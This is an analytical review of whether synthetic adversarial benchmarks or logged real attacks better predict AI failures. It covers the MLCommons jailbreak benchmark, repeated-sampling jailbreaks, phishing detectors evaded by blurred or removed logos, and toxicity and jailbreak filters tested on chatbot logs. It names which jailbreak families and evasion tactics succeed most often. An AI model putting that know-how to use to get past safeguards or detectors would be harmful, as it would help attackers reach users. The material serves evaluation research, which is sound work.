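# Synthetic adversarial tests and logged attacks: which better predicts how AI systems fail in deployment

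## What an adversarial test set measures and what it leaves out

Adversarial testing means attacking an AI system on purpose to find out how it fails. Developers do it before they release a chatbot, a coding agent or a phishing detector, and outside researchers, security companies and government institutes often repeat it afterwards. When the attackers have permission, the work is called red-teaming. Red teams used to deliver mostly descriptions of weaknesses, but they increasingly deliver numbers too, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. People use these numbers to claim that one system is safer than another or that a fix worked.

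A 4% success rate on the test attacks predicts a similar rate after public release only if the test attacks resemble the ones that come later. They may not, because the two sets usually have different authors with different aims.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and filters

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make a model give output that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. Somebody else hides instructions in a web page or an email, which the model reads while doing a job for the user and may act on. Not all papers use the terms this way. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, class jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection and call the hidden-instruction kind "indirect". The narrower definition of prompt injection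 is more useful for comparing attackers because it separates two groups with different goals.

Many deployed systems also have a filter, a separate model or rule that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. Filters are also called detectors or classifiers.

The basic measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A filter's false negative rate is the share of attacks it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. An attack that gets past the filter still has to work on the model behind it, so the filter's false negative rate is not the same as the whole system's attack success rate.

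What these error rates mean in practice depends on what share of the inputs are attacks. Suppose an invented filter misses 5% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages. On a test set of 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, it raises 480 alarms, of which 475 are correct. Production traffic is all the inputs, harmless and hostile, that a released system receives from its users. If that traffic contains a million messages and 1,000 of them are attacks, the filter stops 950 attacks and flags 9,990 harmless messages. More than nine in ten alarms are then false, even though the filter's error rates are the same as on the test set.

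### Where the attacks come from

Programs generate some attack inputs. For an early version of its jailbreak test, MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, used a program to turn each plain harmful request into several attack prompts through role-play, indirection, translation and similar techniques. This takes little effort, and anyone with the code can run it again.

Human testers, who may be staff, contractors or volunteers, write others by imagining what a hostile user would do. In early 2025, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues noted in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that human jailbreakers still outperformed the automated attack algorithms of the day. They inferred that tests built on those algorithms overestimate robustness.

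Program-generated and tester-written inputs are both synthetic because they were produced for the test. A logged attack is an operator's record of someone trying to make a running system fail, and nobody designed the mix of attacks in a log.

Synthetic test sets can include techniques from real attacks. A jailbreak that a user posts on a forum can end up in a research paper, and a program can then generate a thousand copies of it. The resulting test set is still synthetic, and it leaves out how often people use the technique, what they ask for with it, and what they try next when it fails.

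Most benchmarks are static tests, which run the same fixed attacks against every system. An adaptive attacker changes each new attempt based on how the system answered the previous one. Logs contain traces of adaptive attackers, but replaying logged inputs on a new system is still a static test, because the attacker chose those inputs in response to the old system's answers and cannot react to the new system's.

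### How a synthetic benchmark is built

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to examine because it describes the benchmark's construction in unusual detail, including the parts that went wrong.

The test set is based on a taxonomy of jailbreak methods with four families, eight categories and seventeen specific mechanisms. The taxonomy came from a literature search covering 2015 to 2025 across four academic databases and curated collections on GitHub and elsewhere online. Its "prevalence" values count how often a mechanism appears in those sources, not how often users try it. In their methodology paper, Maple and colleagues warn that oversampling familiar jailbreak styles biases the resulting estimate, and they recommend balanced coverage of the mechanisms to address this. That is a sensible rule for finding weaknesses, but it does not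 make the test set representative of attackers.

The team next chose seed prompts, the plain harmful requests that the attacks would later disguise. They ran about 12,000 public prompts through 12 systems, discarded every prompt that drew fewer than two unsafe answers, and ranked the rest by how many systems had answered safely. From the top 75 in each of 11 hazard categories, two reviewers picked 24, for a total of 264, favouring prompts that were short, direct, grammatically clear and easy to transform. Real hostile requests may be long or ungrammatical. Because every selected prompt had already drawn unsafe answers from at least two of the 12 systems (about 17%), the 11.08% unsafe rate that the benchmark later found for plain requests partly reflects this selection rule.

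MLCommons took its attacks from academic papers, practitioner reports and community submissions, and invented none of its own. Most published attacks have adjustable settings. The team chose these by trying various configurations on about 15 separate development prompts against three models and keeping the ones that succeeded most. The benchmark included twelve attacks, but the results cover only eleven because the team found that its automated judge could not handle one.

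This tuning raises the score, since a user who copies a jailbreak from a forum is unlikely to optimise it against three models first. Other choices lower it. Each attack prompt is a single message in a fresh conversation, with no follow-up or adaptation, and the benchmark excludes prompt injection, tool-using agents and multi-turn persuasion. *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a report on 15 models by Cisco, which sells AI security products, argues that single-message benchmarks like this one systematically understate the risk from iterative attackers. The benchmark alone cannot show whether the upward or downward biases are larger.

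Maple and colleagues admit to several problems of their own:

- One of the three models used for tuning, Qwen2.5-7B, was also one of the eight systems under test, and it had helped to generate one of the attacks. Its measured weakness may therefore be too high, though the team calculates that dropping the attack it helped to generate would not change its grade.
- The seeds are not a random sample of each hazard, and 24 per hazard is few.
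- All eight systems have openly downloadable weights, so the results say nothing direct about closed commercial products.
- Nine people labelled an initial 40 responses. A single reviewer labelled the rest of the 859 that the team used to calibrate its judge.

The judge deserves a closer look. It is a group of language models that decides whether each answer is unsafe, and against the human labels it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for what such errors do to a score. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

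measured rate = (share of unsafe answers caught) × α + (share of safe answers flagged) × (1 − α)

With published rates of 83.6% and 37.9%, the measured rate could not fall below 37.9%, even for a system that never gives an unsafe answer. Yet the benchmark reported 18.65% under attack, so the judge's error rates on the full run must have differed from the published ones. Most likely, the calibration answers were harder to judge than those in the full run, which may have included many more flat refusals. As with the systems it grades, the judge's performance on one set of inputs did not carry over to another. Maple and colleagues say that readers should not treat the absolute rates as precise, and that seems right.

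Subject to that caution, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a "resilience gap" of 7.57 percentage points. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have detected the jailbreak and refused, failed to parse the garbled request, or produced answers that the judge could not decode, but the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

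In an earlier version of the benchmark, from October 2025, the gap was 19.8 points on text prompts, and MLCommons reported that none of the 39 models tested scored as well under attack as on the plain safety test. The systems, seeds, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions, so the difference in results doesn't show that models got much safer in a year. Maple and colleagues themselves warn against the comparison.

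### Why the score need not equal the failure rate

The rate of unsafe answers varied widely by type of attack. It was 35.7% for role-play and template attacks, 32.8% for attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for several other categories, such as encoding tricks and small changes to the wording. The overall rate of 18.65% gives eleven attacks about equal weight, but real attackers may favor some over others. If they all used role-play, the same measurements would imply a rate near 36%.

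The general formula is a weighted sum. Number the attack types, let *w* be the share of real attempts that belong to a type, and let *s* be the success rate of that type:

deployment failure rate = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + …

A benchmark computes the same sum with its own shares in place of the real ones. Here is an invented case with three types.

| Attack type | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of real attempts |
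|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 80% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Weighted total | | 3.8% | 12.2% |

The benchmark score is 0.8 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.8%. In deployment the sum is 0.2 + 6 + 6 = 12.2%, more than three times as high. The model is the same and every success rate in the table is correct, so the gap comes entirely from the different mix of inputs in the test and in deployment. This difference is called distribution shift.

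A benchmark with the wrong mix of attacks can also rank systems incorrectly. Suppose a rival system fails against the three types 3%, 5% and 20% of the time. Its benchmark score is 4.15%, slightly worse than the 3.8% above, so a buyer going by the benchmark would choose the first system. But the rival fails 7.6% of the time against the real attackers, compared with 12.2% for the first system.

A developer can correct a benchmark's mix of attack types afterwards by measuring their real shares and reweighting, but two other gaps are harder to close. First, the success rate within a type can differ between test and deployment because the test used tidy examples, the deployed product has filters that the tested model lacked, or the model recognised that it was being tested, a possibility OpenAI considers in its forecasts from replayed production conversations. Second, some types may be missing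 from the benchmark, and reweighting can't supply their success rates. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes how this coverage gap grows as new jailbreak papers and code appear after a benchmark's attack set is frozen.

### What happens when attackers try again

So far each attacker has had one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

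1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Ten attempts at 12.2% each give a 1 − 0.878¹⁰, or about 73%, chance of at least one success. That calculation assumes that every attempt draws a fresh attack type from the real mix. If each attacker instead sticks to one type, the chance has to be averaged over attackers. After ten attempts, the fifth of them using type A have a 10% chance of having succeeded, the three fifths using B have a 65% chance, and the fifth using C have a 97% chance, for an average of about 60%. The average is lower because attackers using A usually fail on all ten attempts, while those using C usually succeed within a few tries and gain little from the rest.

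Both figures are far from 3.8%. Real attempts also aren't independent. An attacker who learns from refusals is more likely to succeed than the formula implies, and one whose account is suspended after the fourth try is less likely to.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that published success rates can depend heavily on how many tries each request gets. In one study they examined, a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method got 392 sampled answers per request and counted as successful if any was harmful, while the old one got a single answer. A request with only a 1% chance of working has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They also tested Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, using 160 supposedly harmful requests that another team had written. They sent each request 50 times with the randomness of the model's answers turned up, and got at least one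 successful answer for 83% of the requests. The best sophisticated jailbreak in the other team's study had scored 88% on that model, and many of the others less than 60%.

The result shows that repetition can achieve much of the success usually credited to clever technique, but the evidence has limits. The two teams used different judges, and Llama 2 is an old model. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that many of the 160 requests were barely harmful, including questions about how adult websites handle paid subscriptions. The result doesn't show how real attackers spend their effort, which would need separate evidence.

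Some testers have responded by estimating what a successful attack would cost. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research group FAR.AI estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading 2026 models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the models could be jailbroken for under $300 each. For the other two, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000. Unlike a success rate for single attempts, a cost estimate can account for repeated attempts, but it still covers only the attacks that FAR.AI thought to run.

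### The case for synthetic tests

Synthetic tests are still worth running, and the best argument for them comes from research on image classifiers. Researchers spent a decade trying to protect these classifiers against inputs designed to fool them. Schwinn and colleagues recount that later work broke more than 50 published defences, often with attack methods that already existed when the defences came out. They attribute this to researchers chasing benchmark numbers without rigorous, standard evaluation. They fear the same will happen with language models, where the definition of harm is vaguer, the judges are unreliable and the commercial systems change without notice.

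Schwinn and colleagues propose making tests simpler, even at the expense of realism. A test might check only whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect with little room for dispute. Or a developer might train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a hidden trigger, so that everyone knows in advance that a successful attack exists. Most of what they want is much easier to get from inputs that the tester controls, though they are not defending synthetic test sets as such. With controlled inputs, two laboratories can run the same test and compare results, and a developer can rerun an old test on a new model to see whether a change helped. The MLCommons design, which sends each request once plain and once disguised, depends on this control because a log rarely contains the same request in both forms.

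Developers can also run synthetic tests before releasing a new product, when they have no attack logs for it and most need to know whether to release it. Logs contain only attacks that somebody has already tried, but a tester can write new ones. This matters for harms such as help with biological weapons, where waiting for a decent sample of successful attacks would be far too dangerous. A single successful attack in testing proves that the weakness exists, however rare the attack is in real traffic.

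Schwinn and colleagues concede the main objection, which they call the reality gap. Real attackers face a whole system of filters and monitoring and may bypass the model, so progress on a simplified task can give a false sense of security. They point out that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time, and that this trick was found by people, not by automated attacks. A fixed test also compares systems only on its own mix of attacks, and a different mix can reverse the comparison, as in the ranking example above.

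### Three claims to test

The complaint that synthetic tests mislead developers about real attacks bundles together three claims, which could be true or false separately.

One claim is that synthetic scores predict deployment failures poorly. Checking this requires systems with both a synthetic score and a later record of real attacks. The accuracy of the predicted failure rate and the accuracy of the ranking between systems are worth checking separately. A test that puts the failure rate at 4% when it is really 12% may still identify the safer of two systems, which could be enough for a buyer.

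Another claim is that real attackers succeed by making many attempts with small changes and little expertise. The formula shows that this could work, but not that it happens. Evidence for that has to come from records of how many attempts each attacker made, how much they changed between tries, and who got through. If a few skilled people account for most of the successes, the claim is wrong.

The failure of synthetic tests does not show that tests built from logged attacks predict better. Logs have their own biases, such as omitting attacks that nobody noticed, and future attackers may behave differently from past ones. A fair comparison would use both kinds of test to predict the same later failures of the same system, then check which predictions were more accurate.

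## Phishing detectors and the pages that got past them

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank, a delivery company or an email service to steal passwords. Security companies use machine learning to detect these pages, and phishers alter the pages to escape detection. Because the altered pages are on the open web, researchers can collect them and see what the attackers did. That makes phishing a good first check on the idea that simple tricks are enough for real attackers.

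The title of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) refers to a standard academic attack on machine learning. An attacker who computes a gradient works out, for every pixel of an image, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would lower the detector's score. The attacker can then change thousands of pixels at once by amounts that a person would not notice. Computing the gradient exactly requires access to the model's internals. Without that access, the attacker can estimate the gradient from many queries, or compute it on a similar model and hope that the altered image also fools the real one.

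Researchers have published many attacks of this kind. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images, and only 5% covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One paper in five reported experiments on a real machine-learning system. About a quarter never mentioned what an attack or a defence would cost.

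### Three cases from industry

Apruzzese and colleagues contrast this research with three cases from industry, one of which describes how Facebook stops spam. A spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual patterns of activity before a classifier examines the content of the post. Academic attacks usually target that classifier. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which check caught the post, and Facebook can respond differently to the same post at different times, so the spammer has little information for computing a gradient. The case explains why the academic method would be awkward to use against Facebook, but it contains no counts of attacks, so it doesn't show that nobody uses the method.

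Apruzzese and colleagues searched the July 2022 usage logs of a security company's commercial phishing detector. The detector combines several image classifiers that recognise logos, compare the look of pages and find input forms. It gives each page a confidence score and uses that score to block the page or allow it, sending the page to human analysts when the score is uncertain. The search covered the 40 domains that phishers imitated most. Out of hundreds of thousands of inputs that month, the detector marked 9,174 as uncertain.

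Two of the authors looked through screenshots of these uncertain pages for ones that somebody might have altered to fool the model. They stopped when they had found 100 such pages, after about 4,600 screenshots, and then listed the tactics on those pages.

| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
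| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or grids of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tactics. Cropping, masking, stretching and blurring all stop text-reading software from extracting the company's name. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and none of them requires computing a gradient.

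Apruzzese and colleagues do not say how many of the 100 pages looked as if an algorithm had produced them. They judge that the tactics have little in common with gradient methods, but say they cannot be certain, since only the attacker knows how a page was made.

The sample is a weak basis for the paper's title. The detector scored the 100 pages as uncertain and passed them to analysts, so the pages had not fooled it outright. A computed attack that worked well would have pushed the score to a confident "harmless", and no analyst would have seen the page. Even if such a page had been scored as uncertain, the two readers might well have missed the attack, because they were looking for visible signs of tampering and computed changes are usually meant to be invisible to people. The method would therefore have found mostly crude tricks even if phishers also used subtle ones.

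The table also can't show how often any tactic works, because it draws on a collection of the detector's mistakes, which leaves out the attempts that failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 pages had blurred logos and 23 of them confused the detector, while 10 pages carried a computed change and 2 of those did. Blurred logos would account for 23 of the 25 pages in the collection, even though blurring worked about 1% of the time and the computed change worked 20% of the time.

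Only about 2% of the uncertain pages the authors examined seemed altered on purpose. They discarded the rest as merely unlike the detector's training data. Most of these differences came from ordinary changes on the web, such as a company's new logo.

### The evasion contests

The remaining case is a public contest in 2021, in which the organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and seven detectors. Contestants had to rewrite each page's code so that the page looked the same in a browser but every detector gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. They could query the detectors as often as they liked over 42 days and saw the probability each time. The organisers ranked teams by how many evasions succeeded and how few queries they used.

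Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners averaged fewer than five queries for each combination of page and detector, and the fourth team about 143.

By query count the winning attack was the cheapest, but Apruzzese and colleagues think this is misleading. The entrant who placed third worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, who drew on a detailed knowledge of web code and finished on the last day. They reported that they had first meant to build a copy of the detectors and attack that, which takes many queries, and dropped the plan when they saw how few queries the leader had used. The fourth team's thousands of queries probably came from a program that ran with little human effort. (The organisers logged submissions, not hours of work, so the dates are only a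 rough guide to effort.)

The contest partly supports the claim that real attackers succeed through many low-effort attempts. Brute repetition worked, but so did a small number of attempts by experts, and the scoring rule favoured the experts. Contestants also saw a score after every query, which phishers do not. A phisher could learn about the commercial detector in the July 2022 case only by subscribing to the product, visiting the phishing page and waiting to see whether it appeared on a blocklist. Attackers of language models are closer to the contestants, because they can read the answer to each attempt.

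A 2020 malware contest in the same series ended similarly. The best defence blocked 77% of the malware that contestants submitted, but the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector. They used a well-known trick, embedding the malicious code in another program.

### Seven detectors and 451,514 recorded pages

Calculating a detector's false negative rate requires a collection of phishing pages that includes those that are easy to detect. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) built such a collection and ran seven detectors on it in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*.

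The team collected phishing addresses from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body whose feed gathers reports from security vendors, banks and internet providers. From July 2021 to July 2023 the feed listed 15.7 million addresses. A program visited them as they came in and reached 6.1 million pages; the other sites had shut down or returned network errors. Software then grouped similar screenshots, and the team kept every group with more than 20 screenshots. Two security researchers each labelled three pages from every group, compared their labels, merged groups and repeated this until they agreed. That left about 2.2 million pages in 4,190 groups. A fifth of the groups held 80% of the pages, so the team took at most 1,000 pages at random from each group. The final set contained 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands.

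The cap keeps a few huge campaigns from dominating the results, but it also changes the mix of pages, so the average over the collection isn't the rate to expect in deployment. The phishers built these pages to fool people, and perhaps commercial filters. There is no sign that they had these seven research detectors in mind, so the test replays attacks that were aimed at other targets.

Most of the seven work with logos. Phishpedia, a typical example, takes a screenshot of the page, finds the region that looks like a logo, turns it into a list of numbers, and compares that list with the lists for known brand logos. If the best match has a similarity of at least 0.83, Phishpedia identifies the page with that brand and checks whether the web address belongs to the brand. It classifies a page as phishing if, for example, the page has Facebook's logo but its address isn't Facebook's.

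A phisher can evade this method by removing or restyling the logo. If the page has no logo, the detector has no brand to compare with the address, so the page passes. A restyled logo also gets through if its similarity to the original falls below the threshold. Ji and colleagues describe a page with a Facebook text logo that passed Phishpedia with a score of 0.78. PhishIntention, a related detector that also reads the letters in a logo, scored it 0.92 and recognised the brand.

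The next table shows the share of phishing pages that six of the detectors caught. "Known" brands are the 110 in the collection that also appear in the detectors' reference lists. The team tested each detector with both an older and an updated list of logos or screenshots. The last column gives the false positive rate on 2,500 snapshots of legitimate sites.

| Detector | Known brands, older list | Known brands, updated list | All brands, updated list | False positive rate |
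|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 65.6% | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | 74.5% | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | 81.3% | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishZoo | 77.2% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | 39.1% | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 30.6% | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |

The seventh detector, DynaPhish, looks brands up through Google. This is slow and expensive, so it ran on only one page from each group, and it caught 22% of them. PhishZoo's 86% is worthless because it also flags nearly every legitimate page. VisualPhishNet and EMD compare whole screenshots instead of logos. They miss most phishing pages, at about the same rate for known and unknown brands.

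Ji and colleagues report that all seven detectors did worse than in their original papers, and they give the drop from results on curated data as 20.7%. The main text doesn't show the calculation, so the figure could mean percentage points or a relative drop. Points seem more likely, because elsewhere they describe a drop from 66.22% to 52.68% as 13.54%. The choice makes little difference, since a detector that scored 90% on curated data would score 69.3% if the drop is in points and 71.4% if it is relative.

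### What the fall consists of

The 20.7% figure compares tidy collections with a larger and messier one, which is different from comparing synthetic tests with real attacks. Curated data need not be synthetic. VisualPhishNet's reference collection, for example, contains 1,193 screenshots of phishing pages. The figure supports the general worry that test scores overstate how well a detector works, but it doesn't show how well attacks written for a test would predict failures in deployment.

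Many of the misses also have nothing to do with evasion. Phishpedia missed 25.5% of pages imitating known brands when it used the older logo list and 12.0% when it used the updated one, so stale reference data accounted for more than half of its misses. The update removed about a fifth of Involution's misses and almost none of PhishIntention's. PhishIntention has a different weakness. It looks for pages that ask for a login, and 2,155 of the 4,190 pages in the one-per-group sample didn't ask for one.

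Brands missing from the list matter even more. Subtracting the known-brand pages from the full collection leaves 139,159 pages that imitate other brands. Phishpedia caught 31% of those, compared with 88% of the pages imitating brands on its list. Involution caught 26% and 85%, respectively. A phisher who imitates a small regional bank may therefore evade a logo matcher without intending to.

To find out what evasion contributed, Ji and colleagues drew 1,000 missed pages at random for each of six detectors and examined all 6,000 by hand. In an appendix, they sort what they saw into 22 kinds of logo problem, four kinds of pop-up, five changes to login forms and three other problems. They had difficulty identifying causes for the two screenshot detectors, because any part of the page could be responsible, so the detailed counts cover only the 4,000 pages from the other four detectors.

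The outdated logo is the largest visible category when those counts are added together, with 458 pages. Of the pages counted, 282 combined the logo with another one, 281 added text, 217 had no logo and 203 changed the logo's colour. Ji and colleagues list the outdated logo as an evasion strategy. Some phishers may choose an old logo on purpose, but it seems at least as likely that they copied an old page and never updated it.

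The remaining 1,598 pages, 40% of the total, had logos that looked right to the human readers. Any attacks that phishers computed with gradients would be among these pages, and the hand count cannot rule them out. Ji and colleagues raise the possibility because many of the logos scored just under the detectors' thresholds, and because one Facebook page seemed to have changes in areas that the detector relied on and people would overlook. The near-threshold scores are weak evidence, since every unmatched logo scores below the threshold by definition, and a faithful copy that the software cropped badly could easily end up just below it.

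### Crude changes against computed ones

Ji and colleagues also built a synthetic test that compares the two directly. They took genuine pages from the 110 known brands, altered the logos, and paired the pages with lookalike web addresses. Some alterations were visible, such as a new colour or font, and others were computed changes of the kind used in academic research.

Phishpedia flagged 67.7% of these fake pages when the logo was intact. Removing the logo cut that to 11.4%, recolouring it to 17.9% and blurring it to 32.2%. Changes computed using gradients cut it only to 58.8%. Against this detector, a phisher with basic image software would have done far better than one using gradients. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the gradient-based changes, because the team computed them on one model and tried them on others. An attacker who could compute them directly on Phishpedia might do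 better.

Phishpedia flagged 53.0% of the images with visible changes, but that average, though apparently close to the computed figure, depends on the mix of attacks. Rotated logos, which hardly affected the detector, made up a fifth of the images, while pages with no logo made up less than 2%. The synthetic test also underestimated how well Phishpedia would detect recorded phishing pages. It caught 88% of those from the same brands, more than it caught in the synthetic test even with intact logos.

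The synthetic and recorded results together show roughly how often phishers remove logos. Phishpedia missed between 12% and 26% of known-brand pages, depending on the logo list, and 8.8% of the misses in its hand-read sample had no logo. Missed pages without a logo therefore made up about 1% to 2% of the collection. If removing the logo gets a page past the detector nearly nine times in ten, as in the synthetic test, then only about 1% to 3% of phishers' pages had no logo. Logo removal, the most effective tactic in the synthetic test, seems to have been rare in real attacks, perhaps because people don't find a page without a logo convincing.

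### What the victims notice

A phishing page that gets past a detector still fails if the victim recognizes it as fake. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether people spot such pages, using 470 participants in the United States. Each participant judged 15 screenshots, seven of them legitimate. For half of the participants, the other eight were ordinary phishing pages. For the rest, they were four synthetic evasive pages and four real evasive pages.

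Yuan and colleagues made the synthetic pages by altering phishing pages so that they got past the team's own detector, which caught 98% of phishing pages in ordinary testing. The real pages came from the July 2022 sample, where 28 of the 100 pages matched brands in the study.

People recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 63% of the real evasive ones. Among the synthetic pages, they recognised 85% of those with added typos, but only 50% to 56% of those with extra images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background, about the same as for ordinary phishing. The synthetic average of about 61% was close to the rate for real evasive pages only because the high rate for the very obvious typos offset the lower rates for the other three changes.

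Evasion therefore makes phishing pages less effective against people. The share of pages that fooled them fell from 49% to 37%, so the phisher loses about a quarter of the victims who reach the page. The true loss is probably smaller, because Apruzzese and colleagues picked pages that looked altered, which are easier to spot than evasive pages in general. The participants also knew that they were looking for phishing, and Yuan and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how well people spot it.

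Of the 594 answers the team could classify about what made the real evasive pages suspicious, 22% mentioned the text and only 9% mentioned the logo. Victims rarely cite logo changes as a reason for suspicion, though these changes defeat a logo matcher.

### What cheap evasion costs and earns

Apruzzese and colleagues explain the preference for simple tricks by economics. Their argument fits into a short formula. Let *p* be the chance that a page escapes detection, *h* the share of visitors it deceives, *V* what the page would earn if it deceived every visitor, and *c* the cost of making it. Then

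expected profit = *p* × *h* × *V* − *c*

By the user study's figures, altering a page lowers *h* from 49% to 37%. Ignoring the effort involved, the change still benefits the attacker if it raises *p* by about a third, say from 30% to 40%. Blurring a logo takes almost no effort, so it doesn't need to work often.

A computed change is profitable only if it earns more than it costs to make. Suppose a page that escapes detection earns $20. A restyled logo that costs $1 and escapes 30% of the time makes an average profit of $5. A computed change that costs $30 in expert time and escapes 90% of the time loses $12 on average. But if a tool cuts the cost of a computed change to $2 a page, the average profit rises to $16, which is more than the restyled logo makes.

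Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a Twitter exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He argued that engineering a tool to produce varied attacks with no telltale mark in common takes more resources than the calculation behind them. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone ran them at scale.

Scale matters to attackers because a single fake page or spam post earns little. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that a spammer who posts rarely and carefully imitates normal users is harder to detect, and they consider it acceptable for Facebook's activity checks to miss such people because there are few of them. That is a sensible use of a security budget, but it means that logs will tend to under-record the most careful attackers, and correcting for this requires evidence from outside the logs.

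Computed attacks may be effective even though they are rare in the logs. In 2025, Google researchers studying malware detection in Gmail found that computed changes to files could defeat a machine-learning component of the production system. If phishers have mostly ignored such methods, the most likely reason is that simple tricks like blurring a logo still work.

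## Jailbreak and toxicity filters tested on real conversations

Phishing detectors missed many recorded pages because their lists of logos were old or incomplete. Early chatbot filters had a similar problem because their developers had trained them mostly on comments from social media and discussion pages, and people write differently to a chatbot.

### Comment filters on chatbot messages

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) randomly sampled the first messages that people typed into the demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. An automatic screen set aside messages that were almost certainly harmless, then four researchers labelled more than half of the sample by hand. Of the 10,166 messages in the finished collection, 7.1% are toxic (roughly, offensive) and 1.75% are jailbreaks.

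The team ran four existing filters on half of the messages. They also trained a standard language model, RoBERTa, on different datasets to see which dataset produced the best filter.

| Filter | Toxic messages caught | Jailbreaks caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 11.7% | 10.5% | 84.3% |
| Perspective | 2.7% | 1.2% | 90.9% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 60.5% | 6.3% |
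| ToxDectRoberta | 22.4% | 8.1% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa, six earlier datasets | 37.2% | 5.1% | 50.2% |
| RoBERTa, Vicuna messages | 68.7% | 83.5% | 75.9% |

OpenAI's moderation tool missed nearly 90% of toxic messages, and Perspective, a Google service for scoring online comments, missed 97%. Both missed an even larger share of the jailbreaks. People mostly state their views on social media, but they ask chatbots questions and give them instructions, so a toxic request can be friendly in tone. Jailbreaks are even harder to detect because much of their text may be harmless. HateBERT caught 77% of toxic messages, but only 6% of its alarms were correct. About 7% of all messages were toxic, so flagging messages at random would have worked as well.

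The last two rows use the same base model, so the gap between them comes from the training data. Of the six earlier datasets, ConvAbuse gave the best balance between catches and false alarms. It contains abuse that people directed at older conversational systems, which fits the idea that training text should come from a similar setting.

This doesn't show that recorded data beats synthetic data. Jigsaw is a large collection of real comments from a discussion page, yet RoBERTa trained on it caught only 4.7% of the jailbreaks. When trained on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements, RoBERTa caught 80%, though only a fifth of its alarms were correct. The filter trained on Vicuna messages also had an advantage, because the test messages came from the same demo and the same two weeks as its training data.

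Recorded text can also show how people disguise offensive words. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) checked whether misspellings of offensive words generated by three attack programs appeared in real comments. TextBugger, which imitates human typos, was the most realistic. Of its variants of five common swear words, 51.6% had been used by at least 50 Reddit commenters. Of its variants of over 3,000 offensive words, only 7.1% appeared in 34 million news comments. The corresponding figures for the other two programs were at most 3.2% and 0.3%. The paper also tested attacks built from misspellings that people had written. A spelling corrector lowered the success rate of these attacks by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 14.7 for TextBugger's. Training a filter on human misspellings from a separate set of comments cut the attacks' success rate from about 75% to 35%.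 The comparison was with an ordinary filter, so it doesn't show that human misspellings are better training data than machine-made ones.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

A filter also has to work on attacks that appear after it is trained. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, all dated between February and December 2023. It used only universal jailbreaks, which are templates that work with any harmful request a user pastes in.

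About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on them. The Internet Archive had saved 188 snapshots of the votes, which covered 76 usable templates. The team used these votes to simulate what attackers might have sent, with a program drawing ten jailbreaks a day. They assumed that half of the attackers were novices, who choose templates in proportion to total votes, and half were experienced, who choose in proportion to how fast the votes are rising. For example, if an old template has 900 votes and gains one a day, while a new one has 100 votes and gains nine a day, a simulated novice picks the old one nine times in ten, and a simulated experienced attacker picks the new one just as often.

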